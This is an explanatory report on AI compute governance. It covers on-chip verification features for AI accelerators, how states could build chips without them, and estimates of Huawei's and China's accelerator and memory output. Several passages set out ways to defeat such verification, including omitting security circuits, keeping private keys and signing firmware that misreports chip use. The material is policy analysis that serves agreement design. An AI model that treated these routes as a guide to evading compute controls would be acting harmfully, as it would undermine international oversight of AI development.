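# AI chips made outside verification: state production of non-compliant accelerators and the limits of export and supply controls

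## What is a non-compliant AI accelerator?

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers of the largest models need many of them, sometimes more than 100,000 for one system. This dependence has drawn the attention of people who design international agreements on AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips are physical objects that one party can withhold from another, unlike data and algorithms, which can be copied freely. A few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, also dominate the supply chain.

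A non-compliant accelerator is an AI chip whose maker left out a verification feature that an agreement or export rule requires. A verification feature is a function in the chip that lets another party check the chip's location, identity or use, or that limits its use. Some proposed agreements would rely on such features for part of their checking. The party that checks is the inspecting side, and the party being checked is the inspected side. Declared chips are those the inspected side has reported, and undeclared chips are those it has concealed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to computing work, where inspectors have to establish both that the declared work follows the rules and that no large undeclared work is going on elsewhere.

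An accelerator is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the dies and stacks into a working chip. Most of the proposed verification features would be circuits and keys on the logic die, plus firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. Whoever designs the logic die therefore largely decides whether the chip has these features.

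Accelerators differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated computing capacity of a single H100, so a chip with half the H100's rated speed counts as half a unit. Memory, networking and software determine how much of the rated speed a real cluster delivers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts of power, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

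### The features on offer

Built-in checks vary in how ready they are, though policy papers tend to discuss them as if they were all equally ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness, from those companies already run to those nobody has prototyped. The five features that matter most here are at quite different points on that scale.

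Secure boot comes first because the others depend on it. The manufacturer signs each version of the chip's firmware with a private key. At start-up, the chip checks the signature against key material fixed in the silicon at the factory, and it doesn't run firmware that fails the check. An owner therefore can't simply load a version that leaves out functions they don't want. The H100 already has secure boot.

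Remote attestation uses the same keys. The chip signs a short report on its identity and the firmware it is running, and a distant party verifies the signature. This is also available commercially. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, confirms cryptographically that a GPU (the type of processor Nvidia sells as an AI accelerator) is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. This check works on the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The H100 has its own attestation functions, but according to Ansari, the protected mode behind them handles work on a single GPU, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Confirming that a chip is genuine also doesn't establish what somebody trained on it.

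A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs and returns. If the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light; a reply after 2 milliseconds puts it within 300 kilometres. Slow cables and routers only loosen this limit, and using several servers in different places narrows the area. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

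Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tool now on the market, is a step toward verifying AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia now intends to make non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI computing power, install it so that US officials can verify where the hardware is. That coverage is about half of one percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. The tool runs as an agent on the host server and collects data from the chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or said exactly how the location check works.

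Usage metering means counting the operations a chip performs, so that inspectors can compare the total with the training runs its owner has reported. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Meters that could resist such an owner exist only as designs. James Petrie's version spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the die, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and an allowance that falls with every authorised computation. Silicon area is not an obstacle to this design, because the blocks would need at most 400 million transistors on a chip with 80 billion, or 0.5%.

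The same blocks could enforce a licence. Once the allowance reaches zero, each block halts the piece of logic it controls, and the chip stops working until the licensing authority issues a new signed code. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described a less strict version in which the chip drops to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor functions by licence. For accelerators, Ansari lists both the off-switch and the meter among the mechanisms that still need research and lack working prototypes.

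*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more hopeful. It argues that much of the required technology is already in wide use. iPhones rely on it to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because commercial versions protect against ordinary attackers, and few were designed to withstand a government that could examine the chip in a laboratory. CNAS estimated that the leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close that gap, and Ansari adds another four years before enough of the new chips would be in service.

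### No rule requires them yet

No treaty obliges anyone to build a verification feature into an accelerator. Ansari describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. EU AI rules set duties according to the amount of computation used to train a model, a figure that developers report themselves. US export controls sort chips by performance. As of early December 2026, the nearest thing to a legal requirement is the US Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but that Congress has not yet passed it. The act would apply to exported chips, and the committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would allow periodic on-site audits instead of a feature in the chip. Nvidia's demand on neoclouds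 is a condition the company sets for its customers, and no statute requires it.

A "non-compliant" chip is one that would violate a verification requirement that might be adopted in the future. No such requirement exists today, so a Huawei accelerator in a Chinese data centre doesn't violate one, whatever security functions it has or lacks.

### How a chip ends up outside the rules

Suppose that such a rule did exist. Some accelerators would still run outside it, and the reasons have little in common.

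A chip may leave the factory compliant and become non-compliant later, when its owner disables the verification feature. Better chip engineering helps directly with this problem. Designers can harden the chip or add fuses that destroy its secrets when someone opens the enclosure. CNAS regards a more modest goal as the feasible next step, which is to make tampering leave permanent marks. That is enough if inspectors check the chips occasionally.

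Other non-compliant chips would predate the rule or have been diverted to buyers not allowed to have them. The stock of older chips is finite, and some could be made compliant later, since O'Gara and colleagues expect certain mechanisms to need only a firmware or driver update on hardware that already has secure boot. For the rest, Baker and colleagues suggest external devices, such as taps on the network cables between chips, and accept that some insecure chips may need replacing. A diverted chip still has the required feature, so a location check can expose it and the licensing authority can let its licence lapse. Both kinds also tend to leave a commercial trail. Of the 20.2 million chips in the count above, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them.

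A state that makes its own accelerators can leave the feature out from the start, and then none of these remedies applies. The chip has no lock to harden, no key with which to answer a challenge, no licence that could lapse, and quite possibly no foreign seller with a record of the sale. Even if Nvidia made its next generation much harder to tamper with, that would not affect chips that another factory built without the lock. A working production line also adds new chips every month, whereas old and smuggled chips wear out.

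A state might make non-compliant chips without intending to cheat. If its chips need a licence that another government can let lapse, that government can shut them off, and Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. A state could openly refuse the licensing feature for this reason and still offer to have its chips checked in some other way.

In an intermediate case, a state could build secure boot and attestation into its own chips but keep the private key. Those chips would comply on a literal reading of the rule, but the state could sign any firmware it likes, including firmware that misreports what the chip is doing. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. Whether the inspecting side should trust these features therefore depends on who made the chip and who holds the key.

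The possibility of domestic production also weakens one of the main arguments for on-chip verification. CNAS argued that only a few countries would have to coordinate, because a small group of allies controls the whole supply chain for the most advanced accelerators. That argument is sound for those accelerators, but it doesn't cover a state outside the group that makes enough slower chips, which an agreement limiting total computing power also has to account for. Ansari thinks the period in which manufacturing stays this concentrated is already getting shorter, and that it may last about as long as the research still needed to develop the missing features.

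### Known, new and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten build on a draft agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025, and divide the enforcement of a hardware-based agreement into three jobs. Inspectors have to make sure that nobody uses chips in monitored facilities to violate the agreement, bring every newly made chip into such a facility, and find existing chips that are hidden.

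If every new chip enters monitoring, the search for hidden chips is necessary only once, when the agreement begins, and the hidden stock can only shrink from then on. But the search must continue for as long as a factory keeps making chips that nobody reports.

Non-compliant accelerators cause trouble in all three jobs, not only the second. Being non-compliant and being undeclared are separate properties. A state might declare a hall full of accelerators that lack the feature and invite inspectors in, who would then know about the chips but have difficulty monitoring them. It might also have a foreign factory make compliant chips and then hide them. The worst case for inspectors is a chip that lacks the feature and that nobody has reported, because the factory is the only place where they could have counted it easily.

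Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about known and new chips, and expect the search for hidden ones to fail first as violations come to need less computing power. Their optimism about known and new chips depends on conditions that a state with its own production may not meet. For known chips, they limit the regime to AI accelerators, partly to leave out older and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security. A domestically made accelerator could lack that security too, but it would still fall within the regime. Their fallback is to check from outside the chip, though they call it an open question whether such methods cover every case. For new chips, they would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. The factory's owner would have to agree to that or be compelled, and they say they have not modelled how the United States and China would verify each other's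 conduct.

The wider literature has the same emphasis. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them, and found more attention to controlling known chips than to the other two tasks. Six of the eight include some form of chip production tracking, but only three include factory inspections.

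## What does a state need to build its own accelerators?

No country today makes a leading accelerator by itself. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan prints the logic dies with Dutch machines, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. A state building its own accelerators needs only enough chips that work, even if they are worse than the leading ones, and it may pay far more for them than a commercial buyer would. So at each step of production, the leading supplier's market share matters less than the quality of the best substitute tool or part the state has or can make.

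The bottlenecks for a state building its own accelerators are a few advanced machines and parts. Chipmaking itself is more common. According to the OECD, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States together have nearly 90% of the world's capacity for processing wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are printed.

### Design, masks and wafers

Engineers describe a chip in code, which design software turns into a layout of billions of transistors. They also license ready-made circuit blocks, called core IP. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using data from about 2021, puts the US share at 96% of the software and 52% of the core IP, with the British firm Arm holding another 43% of the IP. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the US share at 68% for software and IP combined and 51% for chip design itself.

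Even shares this high give limited control, because software and circuit blocks are files, which are easier to move than machines. Lin notes that China, South Korea, Taiwan and several European countries already have meaningful shares of logic-chip design. Old copies of the software also keep working. They mainly lack support for the newest process nodes (generations of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres), which matters little to a state that can't make chips at those nodes anyway.

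Design skill is harder to copy. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 in low-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI attributes the gap partly to larger and denser silicon, and partly to clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units and data paths.

The finished layout goes onto a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. According to Lin, Japan supplies 53% of advanced masks, the United States 40% and Taiwan 7%. Electron-beam machines can draw a circuit on the wafer without a mask, but they are so slow that they suit only prototypes and very small runs. Blank wafers are a lesser obstacle. A few countries dominate the supply of furnaces and cutting tools for making them, but Lin rates this equipment as low in complexity, so a determined state could probably replace it.

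### Printing fine circuits without EUV

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Other machines etch the pattern into the layer underneath, deposit the next film and polish the surface flat. The cycle repeats dozens of times before the wafer is ready to cut.

The wavelength of light limits how fine a pattern it can print. The narrowest line in a dense pattern is about *k*λ/*NA* wide, where λ is the wavelength, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and *k* depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which put a film of water between lens and wafer, have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an *NA* of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners usually have a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an *NA*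 of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres. The finest wiring on a "7 nm" chip (the name is a label, not a measurement) has lines roughly 20 nanometres wide, which a single EUV exposure can print easily but a single DUV exposure can't.

A fab can get around the limit with repeated DUV exposures, a technique called multipatterning. In the simplest form, the designer splits a dense layer between two masks, with alternate lines on each. The fab prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps. In another version, the fab prints a line, deposits a thin film on both sides, and then removes the line. The film remains as two lines at half the original spacing. Doing this twice turns one printed line into four.

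Using several exposures per layer mostly adds time and waste. A layer that needs three exposures instead of one occupies the scanner three times and needs two more masks and more rounds of coating, etching and cleaning. Each exposure also has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and any added step can ruin the die. Epoch AI expects SMIC, China's leading foundry, to face lower throughput, higher costs and more process risk as it pushes DUV further. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) still judge, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, that the NXT:1980, an older DUV scanner from the Dutch company ASML, can make 7 nm-class logic and probably something finer, if somebody ignores or subsidises the poor throughput and yield. A government might well do that for a military or strategic programme.

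Extra spending can recover only part of the lost performance. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin generation. Epoch AI expects TSMC's advantage to stay at roughly two to one through 2030. A designer can compensate with larger dies or more dies per package, but this lowers yield somewhat, and the chip will use more power for the same work.

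Multipatterning also leaves a state dependent on foreign scanners. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. In Lin's data, it also supplied 91% of water-immersion DUV machines, and Nikon of Japan supplied the rest. Copying ASML would mean copying much of its supplier network. According to TrendForce (2025), an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML makes only about 15% of them itself. ASML has more than 5,150 suppliers.

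The other machines are a mixed picture. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, calculated each country's share of worldwide sales for 2024:

| Type of tool | Leading supplier countries | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 4% of i-line scanners, an old type |
| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | 7% |
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29% | 11% |
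| Polishing | United States 60% | almost 11% (in 2023) |
| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | United States 65%, Japan 15% | 7% |

Some specialized tools are harder to source than the table suggests. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, sell 96% of the machines that coat wafers with resist for advanced lithography, and Chinese firms had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time. But the Chinese company AMEC has supplied etching tools for TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm lines, though Lin adds that TSMC doesn't use them for the finest features.

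Sales shares are also a weak guide to what a state could do for itself. CSET warns that they lag behind innovation and miss tools a conglomerate builds only for its own use. The second limitation matters here because Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines.

### Logic dies and yield

TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those figures cover all kinds of chips, and TSMC's share is even higher at the nodes used for leading accelerators. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, TSMC's share of the most advanced logic is around 90%, and most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process that perhaps two or three plants can run.

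Accelerators are a small part of what advanced fabs make. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Much of the rest went into phones and PCs. A state whose fabs already make advanced phone chips can therefore move capacity to accelerators. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small part of its capacity because phone chips, which are smaller and easier to make, were better business. A government could change that priority quickly.

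Large dies are hard to make because of defects. Suppose that defects fall on the wafer at random, *D* of them per square centimetre on average, and that one is enough to spoil a die. A die of area *A* then receives *AD* defects on average, and the chance that it receives none is

yield = exp(−*A* × *D*).

Yield therefore falls exponentially as dies grow. Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 mm². If 70% of those dies worked, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. 800 mm² is close to the largest die a scanner can print in one exposure.

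A designer with a poor manufacturing process can get many more working chips from each wafer by using smaller dies, giving up some speed per chip. Huawei's designs are consistent with this. Its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends far more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change.

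### Memory, packaging and testing

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from ordinary memory dies, known as DRAM. The maker etches vertical channels through each die, fills them with metal, grinds the dies thin and bonds them into a stack. Each added layer increases the chance that the stack will fail. If each of eight layers had a 98% chance of staying intact, about 85% of the stacks would work.

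Three companies supply nearly all HBM. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports that SK hynix had 50% of second-quarter revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. Epoch AI describes all three as effectively sold out. Ordinary DRAM is a little less concentrated, and China's CXMT had 9% of that market in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). A country with a DRAM industry has the starting material for HBM, but it still has to build the production lines that stack it. Patel and colleagues think it could do this without the newest bonding machines, since older ones are slower but don't add much cost.

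The obvious substitute for high-bandwidth memory is the slower memory used in phones and laptops. The 950PR version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has 128 gigabytes of memory that Epoch AI believes is similar to phone memory. It moves 1.6 terabytes a second, while the memory in the 950DT, the version with high-bandwidth memory, moves 4 terabytes a second.

A chip with slower memory suits fewer tasks, but it can be good enough for some. When a language model processes a prompt, the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches, so slow memory matters little. When the model generates an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again and again, and its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, and for large-scale deployment. Reinforcement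 learning does involve generating a lot of text, so slow memory is a drawback for training as well as for everyday use. But within months Huawei put the 950PR into mass production for processing prompts.

Advanced packaging places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose dense copper wiring carries thousands of signals between them. TSMC controls essentially all capacity for CoWoS, its version of this process, which most leading accelerators use. Epoch AI uses industry figures for CoWoS capacity of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 13,000 to 16,000 two years earlier.

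Packaging is a more promising step for a latecomer than lithography. Four of the ten largest contract packaging and testing companies by 2024 revenue are headquartered in China, according to CSET, and the finest wires on an interposer are far coarser than those on a logic die. However, a failed package can waste two good logic dies and all of its memory. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that 80% of Huawei's packages work.

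Testing lets a fab find bad dies early, before it attaches scarce memory to them. Chinese suppliers have 69% of the market for the simplest class of testers but only 5% for the class that tests complex logic chips. A state with worse testers could still ship accelerators, but it would throw away more good memory with bad logic, and more of its chips would fail in service.

### How many wafers do 100,000 chips take?

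A rough calculation combines these steps, using Epoch AI's die sizes for the Ascend 910C and 950DT, a standard 300 mm wafer, and an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, which was not measured at any fab. Both chips have two logic dies. The 910C has eight memory stacks, and the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT has four.

| | Smaller die (Ascend 950) | Larger die (Ascend 910C) |
|---|---|---|
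| Die area | 400 mm² | 665 mm² |
| Dies on a wafer | about 143 | about 80 |
| Yield | 45% | 26% |
| Working dies per wafer | about 64 | about 21 |
| Chips per wafer | about 32 | about 10 |
| Wafers for 100,000 chips | about 3,100 | about 9,500 |
| Memory stacks for 100,000 chips | 400,000 | 800,000 |

Packaging losses increase these requirements. If 80% of packages work, the smaller-die chips need about 3,900 wafers and 500,000 stacks, and the larger-die chips need about 11,800 wafers and a million stacks.

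The wafer count is small for a large fab. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At that rate, 3,100 wafers would take about two days and 9,500 about six. The state in this example would run short of memory long before it ran short of logic wafers. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in all of 2026, so 800,000 stacks would take nearly five months of that output.

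That conclusion depends on the defect density, which outsiders rarely know. Epoch AI's phone-chip example implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, which raises the two wafer counts to about 4,000 and 14,000 before packaging losses. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, they would be about 10,000 and 70,000. A fab with a very high defect density can therefore still make the smaller dies in quantity, but making the large ones would take up much more of its capacity.

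The formula also overstates the waste, because it counts every die with a defect as scrap. An accelerator's logic die contains many identical arithmetic units, and if the defect falls in one of them, the maker can switch that unit off and sell the die as a slower chip. For a state that cares about total computing power, ten chips at 90% of full speed are about as useful as nine at full speed.

### From chips to a working cluster

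To train a large model, a state also needs a fast network to connect its accelerators. Nvidia links 72 GPUs in one rack, and any two can exchange data at full speed, 0.9 terabytes a second in each direction. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips across 16 racks, at 0.4 terabytes a second per chip, and a planned system would connect 8,192. At that size, Huawei can't offer full speed between every pair of chips, so performance depends on keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Larger networks also need more switches, optical links and power, and they break down more often.

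The switches also contain advanced chips. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has had some of these made at TSMC through shell companies, which left SMIC's capacity free for Ascend dies. A state that had to make all its chips at home would have to split its wafers between accelerators and the chips that connect them, so the wafer counts above are a minimum for a usable cluster.

Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which developers have spent years tuning. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Software can make a large difference even on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (word fragments) per second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

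A count in H100-equivalents will at first overstate the useful performance of a new producer's chips, because the software for them will be bad. But engineers can improve the software without any restricted machine, and each improvement speeds up chips that are already installed.

### Where the verification feature goes in

The verification feature enters this chain at three points. The first is circuit design, where engineers have to lay out the block that checks firmware signatures at start-up, the protected storage for keys, and any meters or off-switches. Once the fab has made the masks, adding these circuits requires a new set.

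The maker adds a chip's keys at the factory, commonly by blowing microscopic fuses in the silicon during testing. Every chip of a model can carry the same public key for checking firmware, but each also needs its own secret key, and the maker has to keep a list of the matching public keys. Without a trustworthy list, a remote server can't distinguish a real chip from a computer imitating one.

Firmware does the rest, including replying to location challenges, reading the meters and handling licences. It's the easiest part to change after sale, but it can't be more trustworthy than the circuits and keys underneath. Koopmanschap and Barten found on-chip verification in four of the eight proposals they compared, and licensing through firmware in three. All of these proposals assume that whoever built the circuits and installed the keys was cooperative.

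A designer who leaves the feature out loses no performance, because these circuits do none of the arithmetic that users pay for. Omitting it also saves little in manufacturing. If Petrie's security blocks took up 0.5% of a 400 mm² die, leaving them out would raise the yield from 44.8% to 44.9% under the yield formula, or about one extra working die for every four wafers. The designer would save more by skipping the years of hardening, and could still keep security functions that serve its own interests, such as stopping rivals from copying the firmware.

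Unlike everything else a state needs for production, the verification feature can be left out without making the chips fewer or slower. A shortage of good scanners or memory does reduce output or speed, and foreign governments can make both components hard to obtain. Outsiders can influence whether the verification feature is included only when part of the work happens abroad. For example, a foreign foundry could ask to see the security circuits in the layout before it makes the masks, and refuse the order if they are missing.

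## Which states could make accelerators, and how many?

States vary greatly in how much of this work they have to buy abroad. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together cover every step of the supply chain. China makes accelerators in large numbers while under export controls, partly from foreign components. Most other states have no fab that could make a useful logic die, so they depend on what these countries supply.

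### The United States and its allies

South Korea comes closest of the allied countries to having a complete domestic supply chain. Samsung runs an advanced foundry and makes HBM, and SK hynix is the largest HBM supplier, so South Korean firms could probably build a whole accelerator as long as they kept their Dutch lithography scanners running. The other allies have larger gaps. Taiwan, for example, depends on foreign firms for HBM.

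The United States and China together make nearly all of the world's accelerators. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites an estimate that the United States accounted for about 94% of the world's AI chip supply in the first half of 2026 and China for 6%. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents, and nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Epoch AI's figures exclude Google, Amazon and AMD, whose output is also large, given that Nvidia uses only about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

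In an agreement between the United States and China, China would have more to verify. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents. If Chinese inspectors missed one in every 26 chips that Nvidia shipped that year, the missed chips would have as much computing power as Huawei's entire output. The inspectors would also have to count chips in Taiwan and South Korea, where most of the fabs and packaging lines are.

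If the US government wanted non-compliant chips, it could use the existing chip industry to make them. Nvidia could order a second set of masks without the security circuits, or sign firmware that misreports what the chip is doing. Either way, the chips would come off the same production lines as the compliant ones.

### States without advanced fabs

Russia, Iran, North Korea and India have no fab that makes logic chips at 7 nm. Russia's commercial plants work at roughly 65 nm and coarser, and the large fab that India's Tata group is building in Gujarat is for 28 nm and older processes. A coarse process can still produce an accelerator, but a poor one. If the lines are three times as wide, only about a ninth as many circuits fit in the same area, and each operation takes more power. These states would also need foreign memory and machines.

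Other states can buy chips more easily than they can make them, so Chinese production matters to them too. Huawei rotating chairman Eric Xu said in September 2026 that the company lacks the capacity to meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. The Vietnamese article *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that he has no plans for large exports, though countries with an urgent need may get limited quantities. If Chinese output exceeded Chinese demand, a state with no fab could buy accelerators made without the required feature.

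### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production by counting memory, Huawei's scarcest part. It added up the memory supply from each source, matched it to the chips that could use it, and allowed for losses in packaging. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend units, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table's last column divides Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents according to each chip's rated speed.

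| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from a stockpile and from smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and an Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100. The older 910C has no built-in support for FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers, where it counts as nearly 0.8 of an H100. The 910C, which relies on foreign memory, is therefore the faster of the two Ascend chips on paper, and it makes up 29% of the chips but almost 40% of the computing power.

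The 910C row shows how the method works. Chinese firms had accumulated about 13 million HBM stacks by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C takes eight stacks, and its predecessor, the 910B, takes four. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used this stock to make about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but with a fifth of packages failing, Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them. The remaining 2.8 million could fill 350,000 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work. Memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, for a total of 430,000.

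Some of these inputs are much weaker than others. Epoch AI bases its smuggling estimate on the revenue of two distributors. It treats whatever they earned above their normal level as sales of restricted memory, converts that revenue to gigabytes at an assumed $15 each, and calls the result highly speculative. Without any smuggling in either year, the 2026 total would be about 1.27 million units. The largest row, 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, with only a rough check that enough slower memory was available. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but if both reports are based on the company's own targets, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would provide.

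Shipment data for the first half of 2026 fit the estimate fairly well. The market-research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, or 62% more than in the first. That is a steep increase, but Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, so it was already planning to ship more late in the year.

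At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output is 6% of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is roughly seven times as fast, so a moderate error in Huawei's unit count would barely narrow the gap.

### How much memory can China make?

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's output of chips with fast memory will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

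*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) gives year-end estimates of how many of CXMT's wafers will go to HBM.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All CXMT memory wafers per month | 265,000 | 350,000 | 420,000 | 500,000 |
| Wafers for HBM per month | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| HBM share | 2% | 9% | 13% | 20% |

On these figures, CXMT's HBM capacity grows twentyfold in three years, yet HBM remains a sideline. This makes commercial sense, because a wafer of ordinary memory yields more than three times as many usable bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. CXMT's share prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push the company towards HBM anyway, and their forecast includes some of that pressure.

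Poor yield wastes much of this capacity. For CXMT's eight-layer stacks, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the output survives wafer processing and 70% of that survives stacking, so about a quarter ends up as usable memory. Taller stacks would have a lower yield. If CXMT doubled its yield, it would make twice as much HBM from the same number of wafers, and an observer who knew only the size of its factories wouldn't notice the increase.

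Epoch AI uses these wafer figures to estimate what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM and 75% of CXMT's in 2026, with the CXMT share falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also adjusts for timing, because the wafer figures describe the last weeks of each year and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these two timing adjustments cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

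The result is about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under a million in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much.

That 1% understates what China could make from its own parts, because it covers only chips with HBM and leaves out the 950PR, whose slower memory China can already make. Adding the 750,000 950PRs brings the 2026 total of chips using Chinese memory to 990,000, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Most of them would be poor at generating long answers, but an agreement would still have to count them as accelerators.

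Reports from late 2026 suggest that the estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from November, concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT was reportedly making the newer HBM3E only in early runs before full qualification. Huawei ships chips with HBM of its own design but doesn't name the factory that makes it. The 240,000 chips for 2026 would need about 1.2 million working stacks, allowing for packaging losses, so if the estimate is right, someone must be producing more than samples.

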